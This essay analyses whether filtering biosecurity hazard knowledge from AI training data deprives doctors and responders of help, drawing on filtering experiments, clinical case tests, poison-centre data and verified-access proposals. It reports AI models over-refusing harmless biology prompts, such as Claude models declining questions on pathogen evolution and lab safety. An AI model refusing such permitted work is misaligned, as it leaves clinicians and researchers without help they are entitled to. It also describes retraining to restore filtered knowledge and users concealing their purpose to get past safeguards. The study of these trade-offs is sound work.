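The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though part of that may be skill at multiple-choice tests. The hidden-option scores are closer to a doctor's situation, because a doctor who describes a fever and a bloody cough has no list of options to give the model. The filtered models lost little general knowledge and kept most of their high-school and college biology.

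The retraining test took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and ran for 10,000 steps on the scientific papers behind WMDP-Bio. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, so a hospital that adapted a filtered model to its own paperwork would not restore it by accident.

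A hospital trying to restore response knowledge might find it easier than these results imply. The model would need to learn how to isolate and treat a patient with plague, not how to engineer a virus, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test how much text that would take. They expect attackers to be limited mainly by a lack of good data, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Health authorities, by contrast, publish treatment guidelines for free.

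The finding that filtered models can use hazard information in the prompt comes from an easy test. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the filtered models both the questions and the abstracts. Each abstract contained the answer, so the test resembles a doctor who has already found the right guideline. They also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It prevented correct answers even when the abstract was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering might therefore leave a doctor unable to get help from the model even after pasting in a guideline.

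### What a milder filter removed

Chen and colleagues filtered for chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards as well as biological ones. Their model's hazard score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is probably a real drop, since each figure has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. But the unfiltered model had scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little hazard knowledge for filtering to remove, and neither version would have helped a specialist much.

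The experiment provides some evidence that a classifier can be precise. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their classifier had flagged and found the kind of weapons information they wanted to remove. They would presumably have noticed if the classifier had mostly flagged hospital guidelines.

Their formal test of the classifier is less informative on this point. They had a model answer ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions to produce the harmless documents, and WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The classifier told the two sets apart very well, but the test could not show how it would score a guideline on treating plague, which resembles neither set because it is harmless but full of hazard vocabulary.

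### Why these scores say little about patients

WMDP-Bio covers six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, genetic techniques for building and editing viruses, enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral carriers for genes, and knowledge that widens access to such work. None of them is diagnosis or treatment, so the score doesn't measure whether a model still knows clinical facts, such as that plague can cause a bloody cough.

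The tests of harmless knowledge have a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their biology score because those subjects overlap too much with the hazard test. That was sensible for their purpose, but virology is probably one of the first subjects where damage to response knowledge would show.

Most clinical subjects counted toward a different score, an average over 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. Four of the 53 are clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine and anatomy. If a filter lowered all four by 10 points and every subject counted equally, the average would fall by only 0.75 points. Even the separate medical scores would be a poor guide to knowledge of rare exposures, because a general medical exam contains few questions about them.

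Rathi and Radford did measure clinical knowledge, but they had deliberately filtered out medicine. Besides the exam questions, they had their largest models answer common health questions in free text, and another model graded the answers. The models trained without medical tokens scored at least ten times lower on correctness than the unfiltered model. Removing whole medical documents did less damage to medical ability, which they estimated as equivalent to a thirtyfold cut in computation, compared with a 7,000-fold cut for token filtering.

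When Rathi and Radford used token filtering to remove medical knowledge from a model, its biology scores fell slightly, while more distant subjects such as physics and history were unaffected. A hazard filter has a narrower target than medicine, but the treatment of plague is closely related to that target and could be affected in the same way.

The filtered models also had trouble making distinctions within the missing subject. They could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. If the same happens with hazards, a developer could train a filtered model to decline questions about plague, but would struggle to limit those refusals to questions about producing the bacterium. The model would also refuse the doctor's question about treatment.

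### Current models on cases of plague and anthrax

The best evidence that AI models have useful knowledge to lose comes from a test of commercial models. On 10 December 2025, Richard Armitage gave 18 expert-validated written cases to ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, and asked each to rank the five most likely diagnoses. Five cases described Category A agents: anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox and viral haemorrhagic fever (the group of infections that includes Ebola). The other 13 described illnesses that resemble them.

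| | Right diagnosis first, all 18 cases |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 88.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 88.9% |

Two models made two mistakes each, and the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. Scores on the five Category A cases ranged from 60% (two mistakes) to 100%, so at least one of the weaker models made both of its mistakes on the dangerous diseases. When ChatGPT 5.1 was wrong, its list of five diagnoses still included the right one. Grok 4.1's list did not always include it, and a doctor relying on a list without it might not have thought of the disease.

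The results compare well with those of the US doctors in training tested by Cosgrove and colleagues, who correctly diagnosed 46.8% of their cases and only 16.3% of the plague cases. The comparison is loose because the cases were different, but the doctors had the advantage of choosing from a list. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also correctly diagnosed all 13 of the similar illnesses, so they were not simply naming a Category A agent whenever a case looked alarming. However, Armitage tested only diagnosis, not management, on which the doctors had done even worse.

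Written cases also make the task easier than it is for the emergency doctor at night. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 29 cases step by step. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the models are getting better at diagnosis when they have comprehensive information, but still perform poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information is lacking. The doctor needs that list early in the night, before the laboratory results arrive.

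Armitage's results could mean either that filtering does no harm or that it would remove a lot of help, depending on whether and how the developers had filtered these four models. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that had mentioned such filtering by mid-2025, but none gave precise details. Jerry Wei's account of why Anthropic chose other defences suggests that any filter on Claude Opus 4.5 was light.

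If some of the models were filtered, the filter evidently left much of the diagnostic knowledge in place. If none were, the scores show only what unfiltered models can do. Comparing the four models does not isolate the effect of filtering, because they also differ in size, training and much else. The study does establish that general models can recognise these diseases, so a filter that removed this knowledge would deprive defenders of a useful ability.

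### Where the boundary is hard to draw

SecureBio's refusal test, *BioTIER*, suggests that a filter might be able to spare defenders. It sorts biology into three sets. The most dangerous one includes obtaining live high-risk viruses, producing agents on a large scale and evading the screening of DNA orders. The paper recommends removing this material from pretraining data. It would limit dual-use research to verified scientists and let everyone have the rest, including symptoms, treatments, vaccines and diagnostic tests, so in theory the doctor would lose nothing.

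In practice, automated systems make mistakes near the boundary between harmless and hazardous subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused more of the 144 harmless prompts than any other models in the study. Sixty of the 144 cover subjects close to a hazard, such as virology and the history of weapons programmes. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of those 60 (38%), but only 10 of the other 84 (12%). For Opus 4.7, the figures were 21 (35%) and 7 (8%).

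Refusals varied across the subjects closely related to a hazard. Each subject had six prompts, and the table counts those that a model refused in at least seven of ten attempts.

| Subject of the harmless prompts | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| How pathogens evolve | 5 | 4 |
| Biology of bacteria, fungi and prions | 3 | 4 |
| History and policy of biological weapons | 4 | 1 |
| Laboratory safety and protective equipment | 3 | 3 |
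| Epidemiology | 0 | 2 |
| Symptoms, vaccines and treatments | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnostic tests and surveillance | 0 | 0 |

This is mildly reassuring for clinicians. The two most cautious models, given 12 prompts each about symptoms, treatment or diagnostic tests, refused only once between them. Most of the mistaken refusals were on subjects closer to a researcher's or student's work. The refusals on protective equipment and safety are more worrying, because a small response team needs to know what to wear. However, with six prompts per subject, one or two refusals could be chance. The prompts were also mostly short general questions, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection, which differ from a clinician's description of a sick patient.

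*BioTIER* measures refusals, but a data filter would have to draw the same boundary, and a single fact can fall on both sides of it. The number of people each infected person goes on to infect is part of epidemiology, which models should always discuss. It also appears in the most dangerous set, as one of the criteria for judging whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic.

Even ranking the hazards is difficult. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the Beam model refused 67.3% of the dual-use research prompts but only 62.9% of the prompts about catastrophic harm, although these should be easier to recognise as dangerous.

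*BioTIER* counts any substantive reply to a harmless question as a success, even if the reply is wrong. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts. It refused 47.1% of the hazardous ones, the highest share for any open-weight model in the study. Neither figure measures how well the model knows a subject such as plague.

### Narrow and broad filters

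While building their classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model judge about 75,000 web documents that their blocklist had flagged. The model labelled only about 11% as containing the hazard-related knowledge they wanted to remove. Their strong filter discards everything the blocklist flags, so if that sample was typical, the filter removed about eight other documents for every one it was meant to catch.

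The classifier could have been much more selective. In the weak filter, it removed any flagged document it scored above 0.0105, roughly a 1% chance of containing the target knowledge. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, and that filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone.

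Narrow filters do less harm, but they may be of little use because they leave too much hazard knowledge behind. Models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some French from stray phrases in them. In their experiments, they switched some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A narrow filter that misses a few important papers may therefore achieve little, which is consistent with Wei's account of Anthropic's own narrow filters.

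The three filters that O'Brien and colleagues compared produced similar hazard scores, and adding classifier review in the final stage restored most of the small loss on MMLU. Within that range, more careful filtering reduced protection only slightly, so the results do not show a simple trade-off between safety and usefulness. All three filters were broad, however, so the comparison does not show what happens when a developer targets only the most dangerous 1% of documents.

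Rathi and Radford tested a wider range of filtering thresholds. More aggressive filters lowered performance on everything, but larger models were better able to learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. Using a larger model should help with a subject such as cell biology, because plenty of documents will survive the filter. It may not help with the treatment of a rare poisoning, because an aggressive filter could remove nearly every useful page.

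Even a fairly broad filter may leave in some of the knowledge defenders use. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in few documents, and much production knowledge is like that. The response knowledge that matters on the first night is simpler and more widely repeated: plague can infect the lungs, people catch it from rodents and their fleas, and the hospital should isolate the patient and call the health authority. News stories, travel advice and history books contain these facts, and some of those documents will have fewer than two blocked terms and so pass the filter. The doctor may therefore still get the suggestion of plague but lose the detail on drugs and doses.

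She could look those up, so g, the share of the generalist's help that disappears, would probably be smaller than s. This prediction depends on how facts are spread across the web, though, and it might hold for a famous disease like plague but not for an obscure toxin.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could run the first part of the experiment that would settle the question without training new models, because O'Brien and colleagues have released theirs, including the unfiltered model, the broadly filtered ones and one whose filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. Researchers could give all of them cases like Armitage's and ask about isolation, protective equipment, treatment and whom to notify.

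A test of this would need questions about ordinary illnesses as a control. If a filtered model does worse than the unfiltered one on plague but equally well on influenza, the filter has removed knowledge used to respond to plague. If it does worse on both, the filter has damaged the model's medical knowledge more generally. The questions should not be multiple choice.

A null result from these models would be hard to interpret. They score about 45% on MMLU and have had no training in conversation, so even the unfiltered one might fail most of the cases, which would make any loss from filtering hard to detect. A convincing test needs a much larger pair of models, which a developer would probably have to train or provide. Both models would need the same later training and no refusal safeguards, or the researchers might mistake a refusal for missing knowledge.

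In the second part, researchers would randomly assign emergency doctors, paramedics and specialists to the filtered model, the unfiltered model or their usual resources alone, without telling those using AI which model they had. Adding a narrowly filtered model would show whether developers can protect the generalists' share while keeping the reduction in hazard knowledge.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose generalists handle 80% of cases correctly with the unfiltered model and 55% with the filtered one, while specialists handle 90% and 75%. As in the earlier example, generalists lose 25 points and specialists lose 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference between those losses at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 540 answers for each combination of group and model. If every participant handled ten cases, that would take around 215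 people, half of them specialists, plus those who work without AI. The true number would be higher because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Detecting only the generalists' fall from 80% to 55% would take about 50 answers per model.

The researchers should record wrong answers separately from missing ones, because a doctor who gets no answer is more likely to phone for advice.

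## Whether training, consultation and verified access can replace the lost help

A doctor who phones an expert may get all the help that filtering removed from her AI model, and more. Filtering therefore does defenders little harm if they can get the same help from their own training, telephone advice, reference works or a model for approved users that keeps more of the hazard knowledge. That depends on who has access to each source and how much a person must already suspect before using it.

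Botulism shows that consultation depends on a doctor first suspecting the disease. A bacterial toxin paralyses the muscles, starting with signs such as drooping eyelids, double vision and slurred speech and moving down the body. According to the *Clinical Overview of Botulism* from the CDC, the US public health agency, doctors frequently mistake it for other causes of weakness, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome. The antitoxin stops the paralysis from progressing but does not reverse it, and a severe case can mean weeks or months on a ventilator. The agency tells doctors how to get expert help if they suspect botulism, but a doctor who has settled on Guillain-Barré syndrome will neither call nor look up botulism. A general AI model might raise the possibility unasked, since at least two of the models Armitage tested recognised botulism from a written case.

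### Training

Training can help clinicians who would not otherwise suspect a hazard, because it teaches them to suspect one. In a study by Cosgrove and colleagues, US doctors roughly tripled their management scores after an online course, so training works at least briefly. An online course can also reach a rural clinic as easily as a teaching hospital. But many frontline staff never take one, including about four in five of the hospital workers in the Riyadh study.

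The number of hazards is a harder problem. The UK's National Poisons Information Service runs TOXBASE, a database covering more than 21,000 potential poisons and toxins. Its *National Poisons Information Service Report 2024 to 2025* acknowledges that most health workers lack the training to manage every one of them. A course can teach the few Category A diseases and some telltale patterns, such as paralysis that begins in the face and moves down both sides evenly, without numbness, but it can't cover thousands of obscure poisons. Training therefore replaces a model's help best for well-known hazards.

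### Telephone advice

Frontline workers often use poison centres, which are free telephone services staffed by people trained in toxicology. US centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, and 24% came from healthcare facilities, according to America's Poison Centers' *Annual Report Shows Rising Complexity in Poisoning Exposure Cases Nationwide* (2026). That is between 500,000 and 580,000 cases, depending on whether the percentage includes requests for general information. The share was similar in Minnesota in 2025, when healthcare facilities, including ambulance services, made 11,382 calls about exposures, just over a quarter of all such calls, according to Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Annual Reports*.

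The table gives British figures on who the callers were in the year to March 2025. It also covers use of TOXBASE, which health workers can read on a website or in an app.

| Workplace | Phone enquiries about patients | TOXBASE website pages | TOXBASE app pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS patient advice lines | 46.8% | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Hospitals | 23.3% | 56.4% | 26.2% |
| Ambulance services | 12.5% | 13.2% | 63.8% |
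| Primary care | 10.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Other | 7.1% | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Total number | 44,717 | 2,344,420 | 222,353 |

Phone advice from the poisons service reaches generalists better than almost anything else. Nearly half the calls came from advice lines such as NHS 111, whose staff have to decide whether a member of the public needs to go to hospital. Most UK hospitals have no toxicology service of their own, and the poisons service passed 2,487 of the calls to a consultant toxicologist.

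Most callers, however, are asking about everyday poisonings. Paracetamol was involved in 8,423 of the UK calls, and staff classed 127 calls (0.3%) as potentially malicious. In the US, *National poison center statistics, 2024* lists painkillers, heart drugs and antidepressants as the most common substances in adult cases, and two-thirds of all exposures needed no treatment beyond observation on site. People who make such calls usually know what the patient took. When nobody knows, the person who answers can ask questions, so the caller doesn't need to have a particular poison in mind. The caller does still have to suspect poisoning, and a doctor who thinks a poisoned patient has had a stroke would have no reason to call.

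Even where expert advice is heavily used, doctors may not seek it every time it might help. *Medical Toxicology Consultations and Mortality Among Patients With Poisonings in the PICU* covers 52,836 poisoned patients in paediatric intensive care between 2019 and 2023. Only 5.4% of them received a consultation from a medical toxicologist. Those patients died in intensive care less often than the others (0.8% against 2.0%), although the two groups had similar predicted risks. The consultations were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the patients may explain the gap in mortality. The 5.4% may also leave out cases where the team only phoned a poison centre.

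For dangerous infections, the equivalent is a public health line. US health departments and the CDC offer emergency advice on botulism 24 hours a day and deliver antitoxin free, according to CDC's *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* (2021). A rural doctor can call the same number as a professor of neurology. But the doctor must first suspect botulism, and the guidelines say that diagnosis "depends on high clinical suspicion". The California Department of Public Health warns that doctors have missed botulism or diagnosed it late when patients first came in.

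An infectious-disease physician in the same hospital is easier to consult about a vague worry than a poison centre's telephone line, since a colleague can ask her about any puzzling fever. But small hospitals often have no such specialist. As of 2021, no low-income country and only 42% of lower-middle-income countries even had a poison centre, according to *Epidemiology, risk factors, and strategies to prevent and manage poisonings*, a review of child poisonings.

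Frontline doctors call poison centres where they exist. *Establishment of the First Institution-Based Poison Information Center in Nepal* describes a service that opened in December 2023 and had advised on about 226 patients by July 2024. Most calls came from emergency departments, and the centre's staff needed help from an international group of experts in nearly 26% of cases. Even in the US, where every state has coverage, webPOISONCONTROL's *The state of poison center services in the US* describes inadequate funding as a continuing threat to the centres' stability. In places without a poison centre, an AI model may be the only adviser available, so filtering out hazard knowledge could do more damage there than in Britain.

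### Reference works and AI that searches them

British users opened about 57 TOXBASE pages for every phone call to the UK poisons service about a patient. Ambulance staff account for nearly two-thirds of the app's use, probably because it works without an internet connection. Written references therefore reach frontline defenders well, but readers need a clearer idea of the cause than callers do. Most TOXBASE pages describe a single product or plant, so the reader generally needs a name to look up. The CDC page on botulism lists 18 other conditions to consider, which helps only a doctor who has already opened that page. Listing botulism on the page about Guillain-Barré syndrome would help more, because a doctor who hadn't considered botulism could see it there.

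An AI model connected to a library of vetted references could get round this problem. The software would search the library for passages that match the doctor's question and add them to the prompt, and filtered models can use hazard text supplied there. Success depends largely on the search terms. If the software searches for the symptoms, "drooping eyelids, double vision, no numbness" may bring up the botulism page even if neither the doctor nor the model had suggested botulism. If the model chooses the terms, one trained without information on botulism will probably search for Guillain-Barré syndrome and find many passages about that instead. The test by O'Brien and colleagues did not include this search step.

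A developer could build such a search into the model that everyone uses, which would give frontline defenders and specialists the same access. The CDC's guidance is free to read, but the poisons service restricts TOXBASE to particular users, so a developer would need its permission. The search can't make up for a poor description, such as one that doesn't mention that the patient ate home-canned vegetables.

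### Proposals for verified access

Verified access gives fuller capabilities only to people whose identity or institution has been checked. Researchers have published several designs for verified access, which naturally complements O'Brien's two-model plan.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, borrow theirs from banks, which must verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. It works in three stages:

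1. A researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, role and purpose and vouches for her. The company that hosts the AI tool keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts.
2. Software screens what she produces for similarity to known pathogens and other hazards.
3. The company watches for patterns that do not fit her stated purpose, and a person reviews them before anyone suspends her access.

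A vaccine researcher who generates proteins resembling those of influenza would pass the review. Someone who generated the same proteins after saying he was studying mitochondria would face more questions. People without an institution need one to sponsor them and answer for their conduct, and Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a further sign of risk. That could be unfair to a volunteer firefighter, since the local university has no reason to take responsibility for him.

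*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* puts more weight on what the user asks. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. In its example, instructions for editing genes require an identity check, estimated to cost under $2 per user, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An emergency doctor could pass the identity check in minutes but would have no reason to hold a certificate for handling dangerous microbes in a laboratory. The paper acknowledges that some countries do not offer such certificates and suggests that developers approve people there manually in the meantime.

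The same paper estimates that only 0.85% of questions would need verification even if the system covered everything about pathogens. That is an average over all users, and the share would be far higher for a student of infectious disease. But a refusal under this design could help even a doctor who suspects nothing, because she would see which credential she lacks. If she asked about an odd pneumonia and learned that part of the answer required biosafety clearance, she would at least know that the answer involved something dangerous.

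The most detailed rules come from Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. They sort tools by how useful each would be for causing harm, and ask less of people who use a tool on the developer's servers than of people who download it:

| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
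|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

A user might show that she is identifiable and legitimate with an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of her affiliation. The developer might establish that she has a reason for access by checking a government identity document and looking for publications, conference talks or an ORCID, an identification number for researchers. A user with a specific project needs evidence of it, such as grant papers or confirmation from a colleague.

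### Who would qualify

A virologist at a large university could satisfy all these rules with documents she already has. A doctor at a rural hospital has an identity card and an employer, but perhaps no publications, grant or biosafety officer. *Know Your Scientist* counts hospital-affiliated research centres as research institutions, but a small hospital that only treats patients might not qualify. Medical students have a university address but rarely a research project. A volunteer responder may have only a personal email account and a letter from the fire chief.

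Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy are often "biased toward users at well-resourced, established institutions" and against those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. For this reason, one interviewee wanted a human to judge applications. Carter and Butchello's rules accept a reasonable explanation when other evidence is missing, so a flexible reviewer could admit everyone described in the previous paragraph, though an automated form probably would not.

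*Know Your Scientist* and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework both cover specialised tools that design proteins or predict how pathogens behave. An emergency doctor has no use for these tools. Feldman and colleagues contrast them with general chat models, which much of the population can use legitimately. The danger for frontline defenders is that a developer will apply checks written for design tools to the fuller version of a chat model.

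The Lassa fever researcher whose requests ChatGPT and Claude restricted might fall between the categories. By his own account, he was responding to a call from Nigeria's federal government for a vaccine, and wanted to know how the genetic variety of local strains should guide his choice of viral sequences. He has yet to test the vaccine that DeepSeek helped him design. He has a laboratory and a specific project, so he could meet the strictest of Carter and Butchello's conditions if someone read his application with care. He would do worse under a scheme that relied on a list of familiar institutions. The only evidence of the refusals is his own testimony, and he does not reproduce the conversations, so readers can't judge how sensitive his requests were. One case also can't show how often such researchers meet the same obstacle.

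### Access by profession

Developers could widen access by checking professions instead of research credentials. TOXBASE, the UK's poisons database, already works this way. Staff of the National Health Service and several other public bodies can register with a professional email address, as can healthcare staff and students at UK academic institutions. The database had 56,925 individual accounts in March 2025. Its pages on toxic doses, which British users opened 183,711 times in a year, would also be useful to a poisoner.

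A developer could do much the same for an AI model by checking medical, nursing and paramedic licences. Universities could vouch for students, and fire services for their volunteers. At under $2 each, verifying the identity of every TOXBASE account holder would cost less than $114,000, so cost is a poor reason to leave out frontline defenders. Security is a better reason, because someone could steal, lend or misuse each extra account. A developer might reasonably let all licensed clinicians use a model with its response knowledge restored, but require a specific project before giving access to advanced virology.

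A doctor approved to use the model with hazard knowledge may still not benefit if she has to choose between it and the general model. She would probably choose it if she suspected plague, but when plague looks like ordinary pneumonia, she may use the general model out of habit. Verified access replaces the lost help in these unsuspected cases only if the model with hazard knowledge opens by default whenever she logs in.

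Cybersecurity offers a current comparison. In September 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI limited the fullest cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, which is unlikely to include a rural water utility. The evidence on how small organisations fare consists mostly of warnings, such as Vaibhav Garg's about closed approval processes, rather than counts of who applied and who was turned down. Small organisations may still benefit indirectly, because a software company that finds a flaw with the model's help can send the fix to all its customers. Vaccines and diagnostic tests spread the benefits of specialists' work in a similar way, but they cannot make a doctor consider botulism as a diagnosis.

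### Unfiltered open-weight models

Nobody needs approval to use an open-weight model. Feldman and colleagues concede that openly released models bypass their scheme entirely. Carter and Butchello add that a developer cannot withdraw such a model, since some version will probably always be available once the code, data and parameters are public. If some open-weight models are unfiltered, both defenders and attackers can use them. The Lassa researcher asks whether a safeguard reduces the risk at all if it just sends people to another system.

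Switching to an open model that has the hazard knowledge is of limited use to frontline defenders. Carter and Butchello distinguish openness from accessibility, because running a model takes computing power and technical skill that many users lack. Commercial services will run open models for a few cents a question, but a hospital may forbid its staff to send them patients' details. Users also have to know why they should switch. An attacker who wants hazard knowledge can look for a model that has it, but a doctor whose patient has unexplained weakness does not know that her usual model has a gap.

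A hospital could solve that problem by making an unfiltered open-weight model the default on its own computers. Someone would first have to check that the model was unfiltered, which is difficult because developers publish little about their training data, and that it was good at medicine generally. The model could then remain useful for years because the signs of botulism do not change, though the hospital would have to keep the drug advice and telephone numbers up to date.

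## Weighing novice defenders against novice attackers

Even with good telephone advice and generous access rules, hazard filtering will probably leave some frontline defenders worse off. Critics can make this sound self-defeating, since developers filter data to hinder novice attackers but also harm novice defenders. Whether the objection holds depends on what the two groups have in common.

### Three readings of "the same population"

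Hardly any doctors, paramedics or students are attackers, so the complaint that filtering hurts the same people it was meant to stop is false if read literally. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti guesses that only about 3 in 100 million of the science graduates able to make such a virus would try in a given year. If so, any measure that restricts all of these graduates restricts tens of millions of harmless people for every attacker.

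The literal reading is more plausible for specialists. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which users had hidden the purpose of research on dangerous viruses and toxins. McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that these users were "working scientists" and that the company could not tell whether they meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company erred on the side of caution. Anthropic may therefore have blocked researchers whose work it would have wanted to support. The cases do not show who most attackers are, since they "aren't typical misuse", according to an Anthropic statement carried by WDBO.

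A second reading is that defenders and attackers have the same level of skill. This one does follow from the argument for frontline defenders, because AI adds most where people know least, whatever their purpose. Righetti concentrates on non-expert attackers for the same reason. He cites an assessment that novices now have at most a 5% chance of making a pandemic pathogen, against 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. His own estimates for a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work are less tidy:

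| | People with the means | Able to make a virus now | Able with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

The biologists gain 20 percentage points and the graduates only 10, but the graduates add about 2 million capable people, compared with about 30,000 for the biologists. Novice attackers matter mainly because there are so many of them, which is also why generalists lose most in total in the earlier examples.

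The third reading is that defenders and attackers need the same knowledge. Righetti names three main obstacles for an attacker: identifying a suitable virus, getting the materials without attracting attention, and learning the laboratory skills. The emergency doctor needs none of that knowledge to isolate a patient with plague. People who warn about overlap usually have researchers in mind. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Anthropic gave much the same reason for its uncertainty about the five cases. Specialists design vaccines, so the clearest examples of overlap support the view that specialists lose most.

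A filter can still hurt the doctor when she and the attacker need different facts, but a developer can reduce that loss by sorting documents more carefully. Better sorting won't help when both need the same fact, such as how long a patient is infectious before symptoms appear. Harm to defenders would be unavoidable only if they needed the same facts as attackers, and the four premises do not establish that they do.

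### A chain of steps and a telephone call

An attacker has to complete several difficult steps, while a defender may need only one correct suspicion and a telephone call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a weapon takes five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. His chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises his chance on one step to 60%, his overall chance rises to just under 4%. A doctor who starts at 50% and has only one step to get right gains the full 10 points from the same help, which could save her patient.

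The chain is less reassuring if AI helps with every step. If each step has a 60% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance is 7.8%, two and a half times what it was. The gain is still less than 5 percentage points, but a developer worried about catastrophe has to care about the ratio, because the expected number of successful attacks rises by the same factor. Righetti similarly argues that removing several layers of defence at once does much more damage than removing one.

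The multiplication also supports the case for filtering, because a filter can help without removing everything an attacker might want to know. If it takes away the AI's help at just one step, returning him to 50% there, his overall chance of success falls from 7.8% to 6.5%.

The attacker has the advantage of time because he can retry a failed step. If he has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, he has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The doctor can't treat the same patient ten times. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could repeat tasks as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They did not complete the core sequence more often, partly because the models frequently got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in another task. But Hong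 and colleagues note that people who reach a later step may be more likely to finish eventually. A real attacker could also continue beyond eight weeks or wait for a better model.

Some researchers think the long chain of steps gives less protection than people assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, object to safety assessments that rely on the need for tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to put into words. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

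Novices can have accurate guidance and still fail to produce a virus, and most of those in the laboratory trial failed with newer models. A few completed the core tasks, but they worked with a harmless virus and were given all the materials. The average failure rate is only partly reassuring, because one success could be enough to cause harm.

### When filtering breaks even

A filter breaks even when it prevents as many deaths, on average, as it causes. The condition is simple:

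required cut in the yearly chance of an attack = deaths the filter causes per year ÷ deaths in an attack

Suppose filtering causes 50 deaths a year because frontline defenders handle some cases worse, and an attack would kill one million people. The filter then prevents as many deaths as it causes, on average, if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 20,000 (50 divided by 1,000,000). Nobody could detect a change that small, such as a fall from 60 in 20,000 to 59 in 20,000, by counting attacks.

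Changing either number moves the answer a long way:

| Lives lost to filtering per year | Attack kills 100,000 | Attack kills 1 million | Attack kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The required cut in the top right corner is one ten-thousandth of the cut in the bottom left. The range of deaths is plausible, since Righetti's range for an epidemic that takes hold is 100,000 to 10 million, with a central estimate of 2.5 million.

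The number of lives lost to filtering is just as uncertain. The earlier loss formula gives 50 deaths a year if clinicians rely on a general model in 1,000 hazard cases a year, filtering lowers their chance of acting correctly by 25 percentage points, and one avoidable death occurs for every five mishandled cases. Nobody has measured any of these three numbers. Where plague and anthrax are very rare, those diseases alone could not account for 1,000 cases a year, but a filter that also removed much of toxicology might affect that many.

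The simple condition also leaves out the extra deaths that may occur in the remaining attacks if frontline clinicians recognise them later because their model lacks the knowledge. Suppose a filter lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 0.30% to 0.29%. With a million deaths per attack, this saves an average of 100 lives a year. If late recognition makes each remaining attack 2% deadlier, that causes 58 more deaths a year, and the 50 deaths in ordinary cases bring the total to 108. The filter therefore does slight net harm, although it would save twice as many lives as were lost if late recognition had no effect.

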